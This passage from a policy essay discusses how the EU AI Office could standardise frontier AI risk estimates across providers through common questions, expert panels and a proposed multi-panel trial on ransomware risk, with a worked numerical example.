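The AI Office is the natural body to set common questions because it chairs the signatories' taskforce, receives the Model Reports and can issue guidance. It is less well placed to collect candid answers, because it can also propose fines. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter also worried about the Office's capacity. They wrote that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development and thinking about what it meant, and they asked for a foresight unit. Such a unit could write and revise the questions.

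The Commission has since appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, who serve for two years. The Brussels Times lists their fields as frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, and the subjects they cover include systemic risks and evaluation methods. The AI Act requires them to be independent of AI providers, which makes them good peer reviewers for a shared study. They would have gaps as a forecasting panel, since the listed fields don't ensure that it includes a virologist who has grown the relevant viruses or a detective who has followed ransomware payments.

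The panel works alongside an Advisory Forum of 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, members provide opinions and written contributions when the Commission or the AI Board asks. The forum could suggest scenarios that specialists had missed, but it shouldn't estimate the risk of particular models, because members from industry might be rating a competitor or a supplier.

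The Office has also hired a consortium to help with cyber risk. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the consulting firm Capgemini leads it, working with another consultancy, Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory, LNE. Capgemini will model emerging risks of cyber offence, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and assess models on request. If the work includes a published model of how attacks cause damage, it could serve as the joint study of gangs and victims. ITPro emphasises tests, such as whether a model can find flaws in software, and doesn't say how the consortium will arrive at figures that tests can't supply. Both consultancies also advise businesses on AI, so they should disclose any work for the providers they assess.

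The Office has moved faster on rules for people who test models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on how independent and qualified external evaluators should be. The Office could adapt much the same requirements for people who estimate risks, rather than write new ones from scratch.

### Objections and replies

If providers all relied on a single panel, their estimates would share its mistakes. This matters less for ranking models, because some of the mistakes cancel out. A panel that estimates every risk at three times its true level will still rank the more dangerous model first. The same mistakes don't cancel out when the Office or a provider compares an estimate with a fixed limit, because the estimate itself has to be accurate. Having two or three panels answer the same questions would give some protection, but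 would cost two or three times as much.

Repeated joint forecasts have a related weakness, because providers will see the last pooled figure before they answer again. In the earlier example, the six answers ran from 4 to 34 months. If every provider moves halfway to the mean in each round, the range shrinks from 30 months to 15 and then to 7.5. The industry would seem to be reaching agreement, though nobody had learned anything about AI. The collector can ask for each new answer, with reasons, before it releases the previous result. It should also publish the spread of the first answers, to show how much providers agreed before they saw a pooled figure.

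Competition law is a serious obstacle. The date on which a company expects to have a more capable model roughly indicates when it plans to launch, and EU law restricts what rivals may tell each other about their plans. The Commission's guidelines are more lenient about aggregated data if nobody can identify one company's answer, but that is hard to achieve with so few providers. If the six repeat their answers, a seventh joins, and the mean falls from 18 months to 16, the total rises from 108 to 112, so everybody can work out that the newcomer answered 4 months. An independent collector could publish only medians and broad ranges, and delay the result whenever the membership changes. That would probably satisfy the lawyers, but it would make the figure even less informative about individual companies, which was already its main defect.

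An outside panel without access to confidential evidence may underestimate a model's risk because it hasn't seen the worst test results, or overestimate it because it hasn't seen how well an unpublished safeguard works. The Office already receives confidential material that the AI Act obliges it to protect, so it could give a small panel access under the same rules. Nobody knows how much the missing evidence affects the panel's estimates, but an organiser could find out by asking for them before and after the panel sees the confidential file.

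Providers may also answer strategically. If the company that expects a dangerous model in 4 months says 40, the mean rises from 18 months to 24 and the median from 19 to 22. Anonymity makes this less risky for the company, because no outsider can later confront it with its forecast. The collector could keep individual answers sealed and release each company's record of accuracy once the dates have passed. A company that misreported would then gain a few months of less scrutiny but end up with a visibly bad record. This would deter companies only if customers or regulators paid attention to such records, and so far none have been available to them.

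Common questions could still discourage providers from adding scenarios specific to their own models, such as one about agents that can open bank accounts. To avoid this, every provider would estimate a common core of scenarios and report its own additions separately. The Office would compare only the core estimates. It could then ask the other providers about any addition that looked relevant to them, and move it into the core the following year.

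### A trial that could settle the question

All of this assumes that panels are an important source of the differences between providers' estimates, but nobody has measured how much they contribute. The SSHAC committee inferred the role of procedure from two finished studies. An AI trial could measure it directly by having several panels assess the same models.

A small example shows what such a trial could reveal. Three panels estimate the yearly chance of a large ransomware campaign for two models.

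| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Panel 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Panel 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Panel 3 | 4% | 8% |

Every panel puts Model Y's risk at twice Model X's. But if Provider X had used Panel 3 and Provider Y had used Panel 1, they would have reported 4 and 2 percent, and the safer model would look twice as dangerous. To split the variation between models and panels, an analyst can express each estimate as the number of doublings from 1 percent. Model X's estimates become 0, 1 and 2, and Model Y's become 1, 2 and 3. The squared distances from the overall mean of 1.5 add up to 5.5. Differences between the models account for 1.5 of this, or about 27 percent, and differences between the panels account for 4, or about 73 percent.

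A trial might use eight panels of five specialists, assigned at random within each field so that no panel is all engineers. Four panels would follow one procedure, fixed in advance, and each of the other four would follow a method that some provider uses now. All eight would get the same scenario and definitions, and the same evidence about five models identified by code names. Three would be current models from different companies. The fourth would be an old, weak model, which any competent panel should rate lower. The fifth would be one of the first three under another code name, with its evidence in a different order, to show how much a panel's ratings of the same model vary.

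With ten factors for each model, every specialist would give 50 estimates, as many as SaferAI asked of its ransomware specialists. Recruitment would be the hard part, because at SaferAI's acceptance rate the organisers would have to approach about 190 people to fill 40 places. They would need to pay well, and they should start with ransomware, which has more specialists than the field of engineered pathogens and less information that has to stay secret. The Office could pay for the trial and a university could run it, with members of the Scientific Panel observing from the beginning as peer reviewers.

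The organisers should write down beforehand what each result would mean. If the four panels with the common procedure gave similar estimates and the other four's estimates varied widely, providers could keep separate panels as long as they followed that procedure. If all eight gave similar estimates, common questions would be enough, and the Office would not need to prescribe a procedure.

The panels might instead disagree about the level of risk but agree on ratios, as in the small example. Each provider's panel could then also rate the same older model, and the provider would report its new model's risk relative to that model's. Suppose Panel 1 puts the risk at 0.5 percent for the older model and 1 percent for Model X, while Panel 3 puts them at 2 percent and 4 percent. Both would find Model X twice as risky as the older model. The Office could compare the reports without convening one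 panel for all providers, but it still wouldn't know whether Model X's true risk was 1 percent or 4 percent.

The worst outcome would be for panels to rank the models differently even with the same questions, evidence and procedure. Appointing one official panel would then produce comparable numbers, but the ranking would depend on who was appointed. The Office would do better to drop the comparison for that scenario and investigate why the panels disagreed. They may have disagreed about a factor that someone could test.

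Eight panels would give only a rough measure of the spread, and agreement among them wouldn't show that they were right. The same specialists should therefore forecast a few things that will become known within a year, such as insurance claims from small firms. The result for ransomware might not carry over to manipulation or loss of control, where specialists share fewer facts and would probably disagree more. Each would need its own trial, though the one on manipulation could reuse most of the ransomware design.
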